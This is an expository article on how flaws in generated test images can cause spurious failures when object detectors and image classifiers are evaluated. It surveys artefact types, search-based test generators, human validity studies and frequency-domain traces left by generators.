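# When image generators cause the failures that perception tests report

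## How a generated image can make a detector fail for the wrong reason

Object detectors are vision models that draw boxes around the objects in an image and name the class of each one. Cars and robots use them to find people, vehicles and obstacles. To learn where a detector fails, engineers need pictures of conditions that are rarely photographed. Many now make those pictures with a generator, a model that produces or edits images, usually from a text description. But generators also make mistakes, so when a detector errs on a generated picture, the cause may be the condition the engineer wanted to test or a flaw in the picture.

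In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) show three pictures of a gymnast that they made with the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "a gymnast in a blue shirt is on a blue and white board". A vision model that should have found a person reported a kite or a toothbrush. Dammu and Shah blame flaws in the generated images. They had reason to, because Stable Diffusion drew people badly, and malformed limbs were so common among its gymnasts that their analysis identified them as typical of the class. But they don't report testing the same model on real photographs, where gymnasts are also hard to recognise. *OpenPose* (2018), which presents a program for locating people's joints, reports that its predictions usually fail on upside-down and untypical poses in standard photograph collections. The errors on the generated gymnasts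 could therefore come from flaws in the images or from the difficulty of the poses. Dammu and Shah also call the case a segmentation failure (segmentation marks an object's exact pixels instead of drawing a box around it) and don't name the model, so the example illustrates the problem for object detectors but doesn't measure how any detector performs.

### What a detector reports and how a test marks it

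For each object it finds, a detector returns a rectangular box, a class name and a confidence score, and the user discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. The class comes from a fixed list. Kite and toothbrush are among the 80 object categories of MS-COCO, a photograph collection used to train many detectors, which probably explains the odd labels. A detector that doesn't choose "person" can only report nothing or choose another class from the list.

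A tester compares each box the detector outputs with a reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) require an IoU above 0.5 for a match, which is a common choice. If a reference box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, a box of the same size shifted 25 pixels to the right shares 15,000 of the 25,000 pixels the two cover, so its IoU is 0.6 and it counts as a match. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to a third and the box no longer matches.

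An object with no matching box is a missed object, or false negative, and a box that matches no object is a false detection, or false positive. According to Feifel and colleagues, the false detections that would most disrupt an automated car are "ghost detections", boxes with no pedestrian anywhere near them. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox, sorts detection errors more finely, into six types. In *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026), which applies TIDE, a well-placed box with the wrong class is a classification error, and a box with the right class but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. If the box around the gymnast was well placed, simple scoring would count the mistake twice, as a missed person and a false kite, while TIDE would count it once, as a classification error.

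These tests need a correct answer to compare with the detector's output. People draw the reference boxes for photographs by looking at them, but for generated images the tester normally takes the answer from the instructions given to the generator. When Dammu and Shah built another set of generated pictures, they kept only captions that contained the class word, reasoning that this would force the generator to draw the object. Such a prompt gives the object's class but not its position. Pipelines that place the object themselves can record both, and *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) scores detectors on composed street scenes by checking whether any sufficiently overlapping box has the class "car". These tests are less work because nobody has to look at the pictures, but faulty pictures get through for the same reason.

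### Where faults enter a generated image

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network produces images and another classifies them as real or generated (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*). The two train against each other, which pushes the first towards realistic output. After training, an engineer gives the first network a compact numerical code, and each code yields a different image. Engineers can search the set of possible codes, called the latent space, for failures. The network enlarges the code step by step into a full image, which leaves a grid pattern that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) identifies as the characteristic GAN trace. Training does not check that a scene is physically possible, so a fault survives if the second network never learned to detect it.

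Training adds noise to images and teaches a diffusion model to remove it in small steps, so that the model can later turn pure noise into a picture. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed code instead of on pixels, and a decoder turns the finished code into an image. Both stages can introduce faults. Denoising determines what the picture contains, so an extra leg arises there. The decoder fills in the pixels, and *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) traces some of the hidden statistical irregularities of diffusion images to this step.

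An inpainting model fills a masked region of an existing picture so that it matches the rest. Testers use it to put an object into a real street photograph. In outpainting, the tester supplies the object and the model generates its surroundings. Much of an inpainted image can be genuine, so faults tend to appear where old and new content meet. The mask can cause other faults, because the model cannot paint a new pedestrian's shadow if it should fall on pavement outside the masked region.

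Here, an artefact is a feature of a generated image that comes from the generator and would not appear in a photograph of the intended scene. Four kinds recur in tests of vision models.

- **Texture.** A surface looks wrong close up. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents FOX, a real-or-generated classifier (a model that judges whether a whole image came from a camera or a generator), and among the giveaways it found in recent generators' output was a wolf's pelt that looked airbrushed.
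- **Frequency.** Any image is a sum of slow changes in brightness, its low frequencies, and fine alternations, its high ones. Diffusion models were already known to distort the high frequencies, and *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* adds distortions in the medium and low range. A viewer may see nothing amiss.
- **Shadow.** In another picture that FOX flagged, a figure floated and the shadows where a bicycle touched the ground did not match it.
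- **Boundary.** Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, gave a standard inpainting model a picture of a car and asked for a snowy street around it. The model went on painting car beyond the car's outline and turned it into a bigger vehicle.

*Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (Borji, 2024) gives a longer catalogue, from mismatched earrings to third legs. A third leg fits none of the four kinds well. It is closer to a case where the picture does not show what the prompt asked for.

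### What safety engineers are looking for

For road vehicles, the search for such failures has a formal purpose under the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). The standard covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken, for instance because the system misperceives its surroundings. Its central term is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to prevent or mitigate foreseeable misuse. In the standard's own example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the misidentification. When a system misses an object, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the condition includes the object itself and whatever else contributed, such as bad weather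 or the object's unusual appearance.

A triggering condition is therefore something a vehicle can meet on the road, whereas an artefact exists only in the image. ISO 21448 uses the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that has not yet been shown to set off the reaction. A failure on a generated image reveals, at most, a potential triggering condition.

### Four explanations of one error

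Sometimes the depicted condition really is hard. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues put 3D models of familiar objects in strange poses, and image classifiers (models that label a whole image without drawing boxes) misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Of the poses that fooled one classifier, 75.5% also fooled the object detector YOLOv3. The images came from a conventional 3D renderer, so generator artefacts cannot explain the failures, though rendered images also have unrealistic features. *VISLIX* (2025) shows a real photograph in which a detector missed a red car, possibly because the car was on top of a truck.

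A failure is spurious when an artefact in the generated image, such as an airbrushed surface or an impossible shadow, causes the detector to fail on a scene it would handle in a photograph.

A third possibility is that the detector was right and the label wrong. Dammu and Shah prompted Stable Diffusion for a cat resting in a bowl next to household items. The image showed a cat's head in a bowl, with none of the other objects recognisable. A test that counted those objects as present would penalise a detector for not finding them. Labelled bounding boxes can also be wrong. Suppose a pipeline places a car of 200 by 100 pixels, and outpainting enlarges it to 300 by 150. A detector that boxes the enlarged car exactly scores an IoU of at most 0.44 against the original box, and the test records a miss.

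Failures with mixed causes may well be common, and the best measurement of one comes from rendered scenes, where one factor can be changed while everything else is held constant. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested a YOLO11s person detector on 200 simulated construction scenes, keeping cameras, lighting and positions fixed. Replacing the digital human figures with different ones, all upright, raised the share of people found by about 17 percentage points. Putting the new figures into poses taken from images of construction workers lowered it by about 17 points. Had the team changed both at once, the two effects would have roughly cancelled, and posture would have seemed not to matter. The posed workers were not harder to find merely because a crouching body fills fewer pixels. In a subset of 130 people, equalising the height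 of the bounding boxes shrank the gap from about 29 points to 18 or 25, depending on which figures were resized, so something about the poses themselves also made detection harder.

### The test that would settle it

If a detector would make the same error on a faithful photograph of the scene, the condition is hard for the detector, whatever else is wrong with the generated image. The failure is spurious if the error would disappear with the photograph and the generated image shows what its label says. An error caused by a wrong label would also disappear, so someone has to look at the image to tell the two cases apart.

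A yes-or-no test for spurious failures works less well when an unusual pose and a flaw in the generated image both contribute. Suppose a detector has a confidence threshold of 0.5 and scores an ordinary standing person at 0.9. A handstand alone lowers the score to 0.6, blurred skin alone lowers it to 0.7, and the two together lower it to 0.4. A clean photograph of the handstand passes, so the failure counts as spurious, even though the handstand lowered the score more than the blur did. Comparing scores instead of pass-or-fail results would show this difference.

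In practice, a matching photograph is rarely available, because a picture made from a prompt has no original scene. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* justifies generated tests on the ground that nobody can collect real images of every scene configuration, and for the same reason nobody can check the failures one by one against real images. A tester could photograph a real gymnast on a real board, but the person, the lens and the light would all differ from the generated picture, and any of these differences might change the detector's output.

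Editing a real photograph keeps more of the scene constant, though not all of it. *LANCE* (2023), a method for stress-testing vision models with edited images, acknowledges that changing one attribute while leaving the rest alone is not trivial. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds a control for models that answer questions about images, in which the editor redraws the picture under an instruction to preserve its content. If a detector fails on the redrawn copy but not on the original, the editor is the likely cause. If it passes, the editor may still have introduced a fault when it made the intended change. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) recommend synthetic images as a probe because a tester can vary one factor and attribute the result to it, but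 they add that the conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is.

### When an artefact exposes a real weakness

One can object that the cause of the failure hardly matters. A detector that labels a gymnast as a kite because her skin is too smooth relies on skin texture, and a human viewer would not make that mistake. ISO 21448 lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour. On this view, an engineer who discards spurious failures loses evidence of real weaknesses in the detector.

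The objection is strong where a similar signal can reach the detector in service. Motion blur and low-light grain from cameras may be such signals. FOX, which classifies images as real or generated, mistook them for synthetic skin and wrongly labelled real photographs of a cyclist and a chef as generated. This establishes only that the two kinds of flaw can look alike to a neural network, and an object detector may not stumble over both. JPEG compression may also produce a similar signal, since it discards fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, which smooths texture and at high compression leaves a visible grid. An engineer can easily check for these effects by blurring or compressing real photographs of people and running the detector again. If it starts missing them, the artefact has led the engineer to a real weakness.

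Attackers can choose a signal instead of waiting for it to occur naturally, so a pattern that no camera or codec would produce can still matter if someone can print it on a board or insert it into the video stream. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, so a finding about such an attack belongs in a different safety argument from a finding about weather or posture.

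Many artefacts in generated images, such as a third leg or a car that extends beyond its own outline, could not come from a camera lens or a compression codec. If a test is meant to estimate how often a detector misses gymnasts, every failure caused by an artefact inflates the estimate, especially when a search has selected images because the detector fails on them. Even when a failure reveals a genuine sensitivity, mislabelling it can lead to the wrong fix. If over-smoothed skin caused the error, the remedy is probably to train on blurred and compressed images, but a team that recorded the cause as "gymnasts" would collect more photographs of gymnasts instead.

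## Searching a generator for failures, and what human assessors made of the results

A well-trained model rarely fails, so it handles most randomly generated images correctly. Many testers therefore use a program to search for failures by altering the code, a list of numbers, from which the generator makes each image. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) did this with image classifiers that read single digits, either handwritten or cut from photographs of house numbers. Its generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses an image into a code (400 numbers for a handwritten digit) and another, the decoder, turns a code back into an image.

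### How the search works

A search of this kind repeats a short loop:

1. Encode a seed, usually a real image whose correct label the tester knows.
2. Change the code slightly, for instance by adding small random numbers.
3. Decode the changed code into a new image.
4. Run the model under test on the new image and score how badly it does.
5. Keep the codes with the worst results, discard the others and return to step 2.

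The score in step 4 determines what the search finds. In one of SINVAD's searches, an image gets an infinite penalty if the classifier gives it the same class as the seed. Otherwise, the penalty is the distance between the image's code and the seed's. The program keeps the codes with the smallest penalties and mixes and alters them, so it ends with images that are close to the seed but classified differently.

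Searching codes instead of pixels solves an older problem, which is that almost every combination of pixel values looks like television static. Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They ran the same simple search both ways, starting from random values and changing one number at a time. As the target, they set a level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal response is compared with its responses to the training images. Both searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image like static, while the code search produced coherent strokes that looked like a digit.

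An image can look like a digit without having one correct label. One image from the search could be a 4 or a 9, so a classifier that changes its prediction for it has not clearly made a mistake. Kang and colleagues also warned that their VAE was trained on a limited set of images and might represent the full range of plausible ones poorly.

The search can still expose a real defect. Kang and colleagues trained a series of classifiers on data with progressively more of the labels for 0 and 1 swapped. As the swaps increased, the search succeeded more often in turning one digit into the other, and this rise appeared well before the error rate on ordinary test images changed. So the number of successes can help a tester compare two models, even if many of the images are ambiguous.

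### Why keeping the worst images favours artefacts

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images at random. Of these, 200 (2%) contain an artefact, and the model under test fails on half of them. Another 50 (0.5%) show a condition that really is hard, and the model fails on a fifth of those. It fails on no other images. The tester now has 110 failures, 100 from artefacts and 10 from the hard condition, so 91% are spurious.

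Suppose an automatic filter then removes 90% of the artefact images and none of the others. Ten spurious failures remain beside the ten genuine ones, so half the list is still spurious. The filter would have to remove about 99% of the artefact images to reduce the spurious share to a tenth. It would probably remove some of the other images too, since hard conditions also tend to look odd. If it removed 90% of the artefact images and a fifth of the hard ones, 56% of the remaining failures would be spurious.

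Improving the model under test raises the share of failures that are spurious. If retraining halves the failure rate on the hard condition but doesn't change the rate of failures caused by artefacts, the spurious share before filtering rises from 91% to 95%. Riccio and Tonella (2022) cite some evidence for this effect in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. In an earlier experiment of theirs, failing images were more likely to be invalid when the search had targeted a high-quality model than a low-quality one.

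All this assumes random sampling. An optimiser selects for large errors, which can change the mix of failures. Suppose that artefacts cause larger errors than the hard condition does, and that the program generates images in batches of 100 and keeps only the worst from each. About 63% of batches then yield a spurious failure and 3.5% a genuine one, so 95% of the failures are spurious. Searching harder lowers the genuine share further. With batches of 1,000, almost every batch contains an artefact, and a genuine failure is the worst in only about one batch in 36,000.

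The result depends on the assumed size of the errors. If artefacts and hard conditions caused equally large errors, the share would stay at 91%, and if hard conditions caused larger ones, the optimiser would help. But artefacts probably do cause larger errors in many cases, because real scenes limit how strange a photograph can look, and nothing comparable limits how badly a decoder can garble a picture. A real search also moves from codes that failed to neighbouring codes instead of drawing each batch afresh, and the neighbours of a code that gives a smeared image will often give smeared images too. This raises the 2% itself, as the search moves into parts of the latent space where the generator had little training. A search over text prompts can go wrong in the same way.

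This arithmetic applies to object detectors as well as classifiers, though the real percentages may differ a great deal between them.

### What 220 people saw in the failing images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to look at the results of such searches. They tested three image classifiers, one for MNIST digits, one for the house numbers in SVHN, and one for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran five tools that produce images that a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter a seed's pixels directly. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use a generative model. SINVAD changes the code that the model turns into an image, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of the model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into vector outlines, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

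For each digit task, each tool produced 100 failing images meant to show a 5. For ImageNet, each tool except DeepJanus produced 20 meant to show pizza. Riccio and Tonella left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no way to describe complex photographs as outlines.

The 220 assessors worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Two of them judged each image, saying which class it showed or that it showed none. An image was valid if both recognised a class that belonged to the task, and invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. They also point out that a valid image need not be realistic, since an altered picture of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable.

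In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people found valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the intended class.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | generator's code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
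| Feature Perturbations | generator's early layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | outlines | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

On average, people judged 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the house numbers valid, but across all five tools only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. SINVAD, for example, reported 100 house numbers as failures. The assessors agreed that 67 were valid, and only about six of those still showed a 5. In many of the other cases, the picture had become a different digit, which the classifier may have read correctly.

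SINVAD and Feature Perturbations both used BigGAN for ImageNet, so their results there help to separate the effect of the search method from that of the generator. All 20 of Feature Perturbations' images were still recognisable as pizza. For SINVAD, the two assessors agreed on only ten of the 20 images and accepted six of those, five of which still showed pizza. Riccio and Tonella think the likely reason is that Feature Perturbations keeps the generative model's internal values within the range they had in training, and SINVAD doesn't. Twenty images per tool is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the search method can matter as much as the generator.

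Among the other tools, DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some images almost entirely white or black. DeepJanus did well on clean handwritten digits, but its outlines reduced the coloured house numbers to black-and-white contours. Riccio and Tonella attribute the pixel tools' invalid images to corrupting too many pixels, the generative models' to gaps in the latent space, and DeepJanus's to the lack of a good outline model.

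These figures probably overstate how well the tools perform. For house numbers, the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of each tool's images, and the figures leave out the rest, which are the most doubtful. Some of that doubt comes from the low resolution, which makes real house numbers hard to read too. More importantly, the study has no faithful photographs for comparison. If an image is recognisably a 5 but has an unnatural texture that misleads the classifier, the study counts it as a true failure. It can therefore find broken images and wrong labels, but not spurious failures in images that people still recognise.

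The percentages don't transfer to object detectors either. In a digit classifier's input, one object fills the frame, and a small change of shape can turn a 5 into a 6. A car in a street scene is harder to turn into a pedestrian, so changed labels should be rarer. But a street scene has more places for a fault, and a detector can also fail by drawing a box around a smear in the background.

### What the automatic validators missed

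Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both contain a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE compresses and rebuilds each test image, and if the copy differs too much from the original, the validator rejects the image as unlike the training data. DAIV sets the limit on this difference using a second collection of unsuitable images, such as pictures of clothing for the digit task. SelfOracle sets it from the training images alone, so that it would reject only one in 10,000 of them.

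The validators accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with people 78% of the time. They accepted every ImageNet image, which raised the average acceptance rate considerably. On the two tasks with digits, they accepted about 76%.

Despite the 78% agreement, neither validator caught any of the 26 images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations that pairs of assessors rejected across the three tasks. On ImageNet, a validator that approved every image would have scored just as well. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's MNIST images that people accepted, because they had faint noise in the background, while the training digits all have perfectly black backgrounds.

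These mistakes follow from the validators' design. A generative model builds images from features it learned in training, and a VAE can rebuild an image made of familiar features even when the whole makes no sense. Some of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures looked to people like incoherent patches of unrelated things, but the validators accepted them because each patch was ordinary. The filter in the invented example removed 90% of the artefact images, but these two validators removed none of the generated images that people had rejected.

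### Restraining the search

Since filters miss so many bad images, a tester can instead keep the search away from them. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows the possible benefit. The study, which again used classifiers, compared SINVAD with three tools that make smaller changes to a seed. It measured naturalness by each image's distance from its seed, using LPIPS, a score computed from a neural network's features. Lower scores mean a closer match.

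On ImageNet, the failure rates of the four tools rose with that distance. DeepHunter's images misled the classifier 2% of the time at a distance of 0.22, AdvGAN's 32% at 0.30, and DeepFault's 43% at 0.44. SINVAD reached 100% at 0.94, but this was a sign that the test had broken down, because its VAE could not handle large photographs and produced invalid images, some of them completely black.

Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that a higher failure rate generally comes with lower naturalness. Their MNIST results don't fit this, since AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate (99%) and the lowest distance (0.12). Distance from the seed is also a rough proxy for naturalness, because a realistic picture of the same street under snow would be far from its seed.

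Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls every code towards the generator's average code. Truncation replaces a code w with w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average code and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 0.6, a code keeps 60% of its distance from the average. They searched a GAN for images at the point where a classifier's answer changes, and two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its class.

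Without truncation, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST images. They accepted 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. Truncation helped less with the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the number accepted rose from 13 of 25 to 17. Pictures of clothing had little room for improvement, since the assessors had already accepted 23 without truncation.

Truncation reduced variety, with the average LPIPS distance between accepted MNIST images dropping from 0.194 to 0.152. Merabishvili and colleagues collected a fixed number of cases in each setting, so their results don't show how many failures truncation removes altogether. The drop in variety is a concern because distance from the average doesn't distinguish a broken image from an unusual one. In a generator of people, for example, an upside-down gymnast is presumably far from the average, and truncation would pull the image towards someone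 standing up.

They also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary. On MNIST this gave 15 accepted images from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6, and it kept more variety. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than using no truncation.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which picks a real image from another class as an "anchor" and moves the seed's code one short step towards the anchor's code. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed codebook and decodes it. LATTE makes one image from each pair of seed and anchor and doesn't use the classifier's errors as a guide, so it has no loop that could steer it towards artefacts.

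LATTE found more failures than SINVAD, and its images stayed closer to the seeds. For one ImageNet classifier, it found 6,284 failures to SINVAD's 815. Average drift from the seed on ImageNet, measured as the distance between the two images in the features of another neural network, DINOv2, was 0.066 for LATTE and 0.093 for SINVAD. Duan and colleagues divided the line from seed to anchor into ten steps and tried the first five. Longer moves produced more failures and more drift, but failures began to level off around the third or fourth step while drift kept growing. The team chose three steps, which seems to miss few failures.

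A failure here, however, means only that the classifier gives the new image a different class from the seed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove an error. When the new image is halfway between a 4 and a 9, for example, a different class may be reasonable.

Another of their experiments, in which they counted images that two classifiers disagreed on, gives more cause for doubt. For house numbers, the classifiers disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 generated images. They are 96.2% and 95.6% accurate on the standard test photographs, so they can disagree on at most 8.3% of those. Either LATTE's images are remarkably hard to classify, or many no longer show one clear digit. People would have to look at the images to find out, because a drift score can't distinguish the two.

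The models that Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) tested in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* included an object detector, YOLOv8, which they tested on generated cars. Their tool, Detect, looks for settings inside a GAN that each control one visible feature, and changes only those to which the model under test is sensitive. They compared it with Mimicry, which blends whole codes. On a similarity scale where 1 means an unchanged structure, Detect's car images scored 0.76 and Mimicry's scored 0.33.

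Detect's more restrained changes left its car images further from the point where the detector changes its answer, scoring 0.64 against Mimicry's 0.26 on a scale where lower is closer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector is robust enough to need coarser changes. They also observe that paths through latent space often drift into invalid regions and produce artefacts, so Mimicry may have got closer partly because its images were faulty. They recruited 69 people to check a vision-language model's judgements of which feature had changed and what the image showed, but these checks would not reveal subtle rendering faults.

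Detect flags "spurious features", which are irrelevant to the task but still affect the model. These are different from spurious failures. For the car detector, the features included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. Real cameras vary in all three, so the detector's sensitivity to them may well be a genuine weakness.

The choice of accepted labels also affects how often object detectors appear to fail. On a standard dataset of car images, YOLOv8 was right 97.6% of the time when "truck" also counted as correct, but 78.8% when only "car" did. A search that accepts only "car" would find many failures in images without any artefacts.

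In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea with a diffusion model that edits images on instruction. They tested a driving model, a segmentation model for Mars terrain and a YOLOv8 detector that finds people and traffic cones for a NASA rover. For each feature, they took 100 images that the tested model handled correctly and edited each one ten times, for instance by changing only the background. Separate models then checked that the edited scene still met the condition under test, such as a cone standing in the rover's path. On average 93.4% of the edited images met it, and 16.3% of the tests failed.

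Narrower edits again led to fewer failures. When the editor could change the whole background, the driving model failed 64%, 90% and 86% of the tests for three traffic rules. When the editor could change only the lighting, the model failed 19% of the tests for the first rule and 29% for the second. The rover's detector also failed more often when several features could change together. Broad edits may be harder because they combine several real difficulties, or because they give the editor more chances to make a mistake. The failure counts fit both explanations.

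The automatic check doesn't help to decide between them, because it confirms only that the cone is there, not that the editor drew it properly. SEFAR also concentrates later rounds on the features that caused the most failures. When the editor recoloured the vehicle ahead, green stood out because the driving model failed 40% of those tests. That could be a real weakness of the driving model. But if the editor happens to paint green vehicles badly, SEFAR would generate more of them.

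## Texture and frequency traces left by the generator

Checks of an image's content are unlikely to catch fine surface detail that differs slightly from what a camera would record. The model under test still receives that detail, which may change its answer.

### Coarse and fine detail in a photograph

In a photograph of a brick house on a clear day, the sky fades slowly from pale at the roofline to deep blue at the top, which is a low spatial frequency. The bricks have a higher frequency, with brick and mortar alternating perhaps 40 times between the ground and the roof. The grit on each brick shifts between light and dark every few pixels, which is a high frequency. The highest frequency a digital image can hold, called its Nyquist frequency, occurs when every other pixel is light and the ones between are dark. In an image 256 pixels wide, that is 128 cycles.

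Photographs contain far more slow variation than fast variation. On average, the amplitude S at frequency f roughly follows a power law, S(f) ∝ f^−α. In ordinary scenes α is close to 1, so a pattern with 100 cycles across the picture is about a tenth as strong as one with 10. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion models departed from this law, often with too much energy at high frequencies. Viewers seldom notice because the fine variation is weak to begin with. But convolutional networks, which are common in object detectors, tend to rely on high frequencies more than one might expect.

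### How generators disturb the fine detail

A generator enlarges its code into an image by upsampling, which adds new values between the old ones. Many older networks spread each old value over a patch three pixels wide, with each patch starting two pixels after the last. Neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel, so the pixels along a row alternate between receiving contributions from one old value and from two. In two dimensions, each pixel receives one, two or four contributions, which produces a faint checkerboard. Training can even this out, but often only partly. Repeating each old value instead avoids the uneven overlap, but the network then has to turn flat blocks into plausible fine detail.

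The problem is harder for latent diffusion models. The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduces each block of eight by eight pixels from 192 numbers to four, so the decoder has to make up much of the fine detail. Together, the encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, which doesn't restore even simple pictures exactly. In *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024), a picture with only two colours had 2,975 after a pass through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *TokBench* that modern autoencoders still lose detail in text and faces, especially small ones. This matters for object detectors because distant objects are small, and a pedestrian 16 pixels wide is only two blocks across.

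Fine detail can also carry information that nobody intended to put there. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and maps, and its training rewards them for recovering the original after translating it there and back. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes recovered photographs with details that were not visible in the map. Many photographs fit the same map, so the networks could recover the right one only by hiding extra information in the map, which they did with a faint high-frequency signal, even in areas that looked blank.

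One remedy is to filter out the highest frequencies. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) did this to CycleGAN's pictures of cell nuclei, and the filtered versions looked almost the same as the originals. But the filter also removed real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei. A tester who filters generated images before running a detector has the same problem, since the filtered images may lack detail that camera images would contain.

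### Classifiers trained on generated images

Adamkiewicz and colleagues examined how well the fine detail in recent generators' pictures matches that of real photographs. They used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 pictures per model for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on each generator's pictures and tested it on real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs scored 73.0%. With only the class name as a prompt, training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 45.5%, and training on pictures from Qwen-Image (2025), which look much better, gave 9.9%. Newer generators generally did worse, though the decline was not smooth.

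To find out what was wrong with the generated images, the team repeated the training on altered versions of them. One alteration was a depth map, which replaces each pixel's colour with its estimated distance from the camera, so a wolf keeps its outline but loses its fur. Another test used a classifier limited to patches of nine by nine pixels, which show the fur but never the whole wolf. In each case, the team trained one classifier on generated images and another on real ones, then tested both on real photographs altered in the same way. The gap between the two classifiers was much smaller for depth maps than for patches. Long captions that described real photographs in detail narrowed the gap for depth maps but had little effect on it for patches.

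They also filtered the pictures by frequency, but their description of the filters appears to reverse the bands. As written, the high-pass filter keeps frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency, and the low-pass filter keeps those from 0.8 upwards. A high-pass filter should keep high frequencies, and the team interprets the results that way. If they swapped the bands, the low-pass version of a 256-pixel picture keeps patterns of up to about 26 cycles, and the high-pass version keeps those of 102 or more. If they instead reversed the inequality signs, the two bands overlap. On either reading, generated images matched real ones less well in fine detail than in coarse detail.

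The mismatch could arise even if the texture in each picture is accurate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that many newer generators produce a narrow range of pictures, often with one centred object on a plain background. A classifier trained on only one kind of fur will do badly on real wolves, even if that fur is perfectly drawn.

An experiment in their appendix removes this difficulty. They passed the real training photographs through a generator's autoencoder and trained on the copies. This kept the variety of scenes the same, so the copies differed from the originals only in how the autoencoder had changed the pixels. The table shows accuracy on photographs that had not been through the autoencoder, filtered only in the columns marked as filtered.

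| Autoencoder applied to the training photographs | All frequencies | High-pass | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy fell by 14 points on images reduced to fine detail and by 2.5 points on full images. The result was almost the same with Flux's autoencoder, even though it keeps four times as many numbers per block.

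These results come from classifiers that were trained on decoded images, where they learned from fine detail that cameras don't produce, and then tested on real photographs. Someone testing a finished detector faces the reverse case, because the detector was trained on photographs and is being tested on decoded images. The experiment shows that the decoder changes detail that a classifier can use, but not that a detector will miss anything as a result. The small loss with all frequencies present suggests that coarse detail can often make up for the damage.

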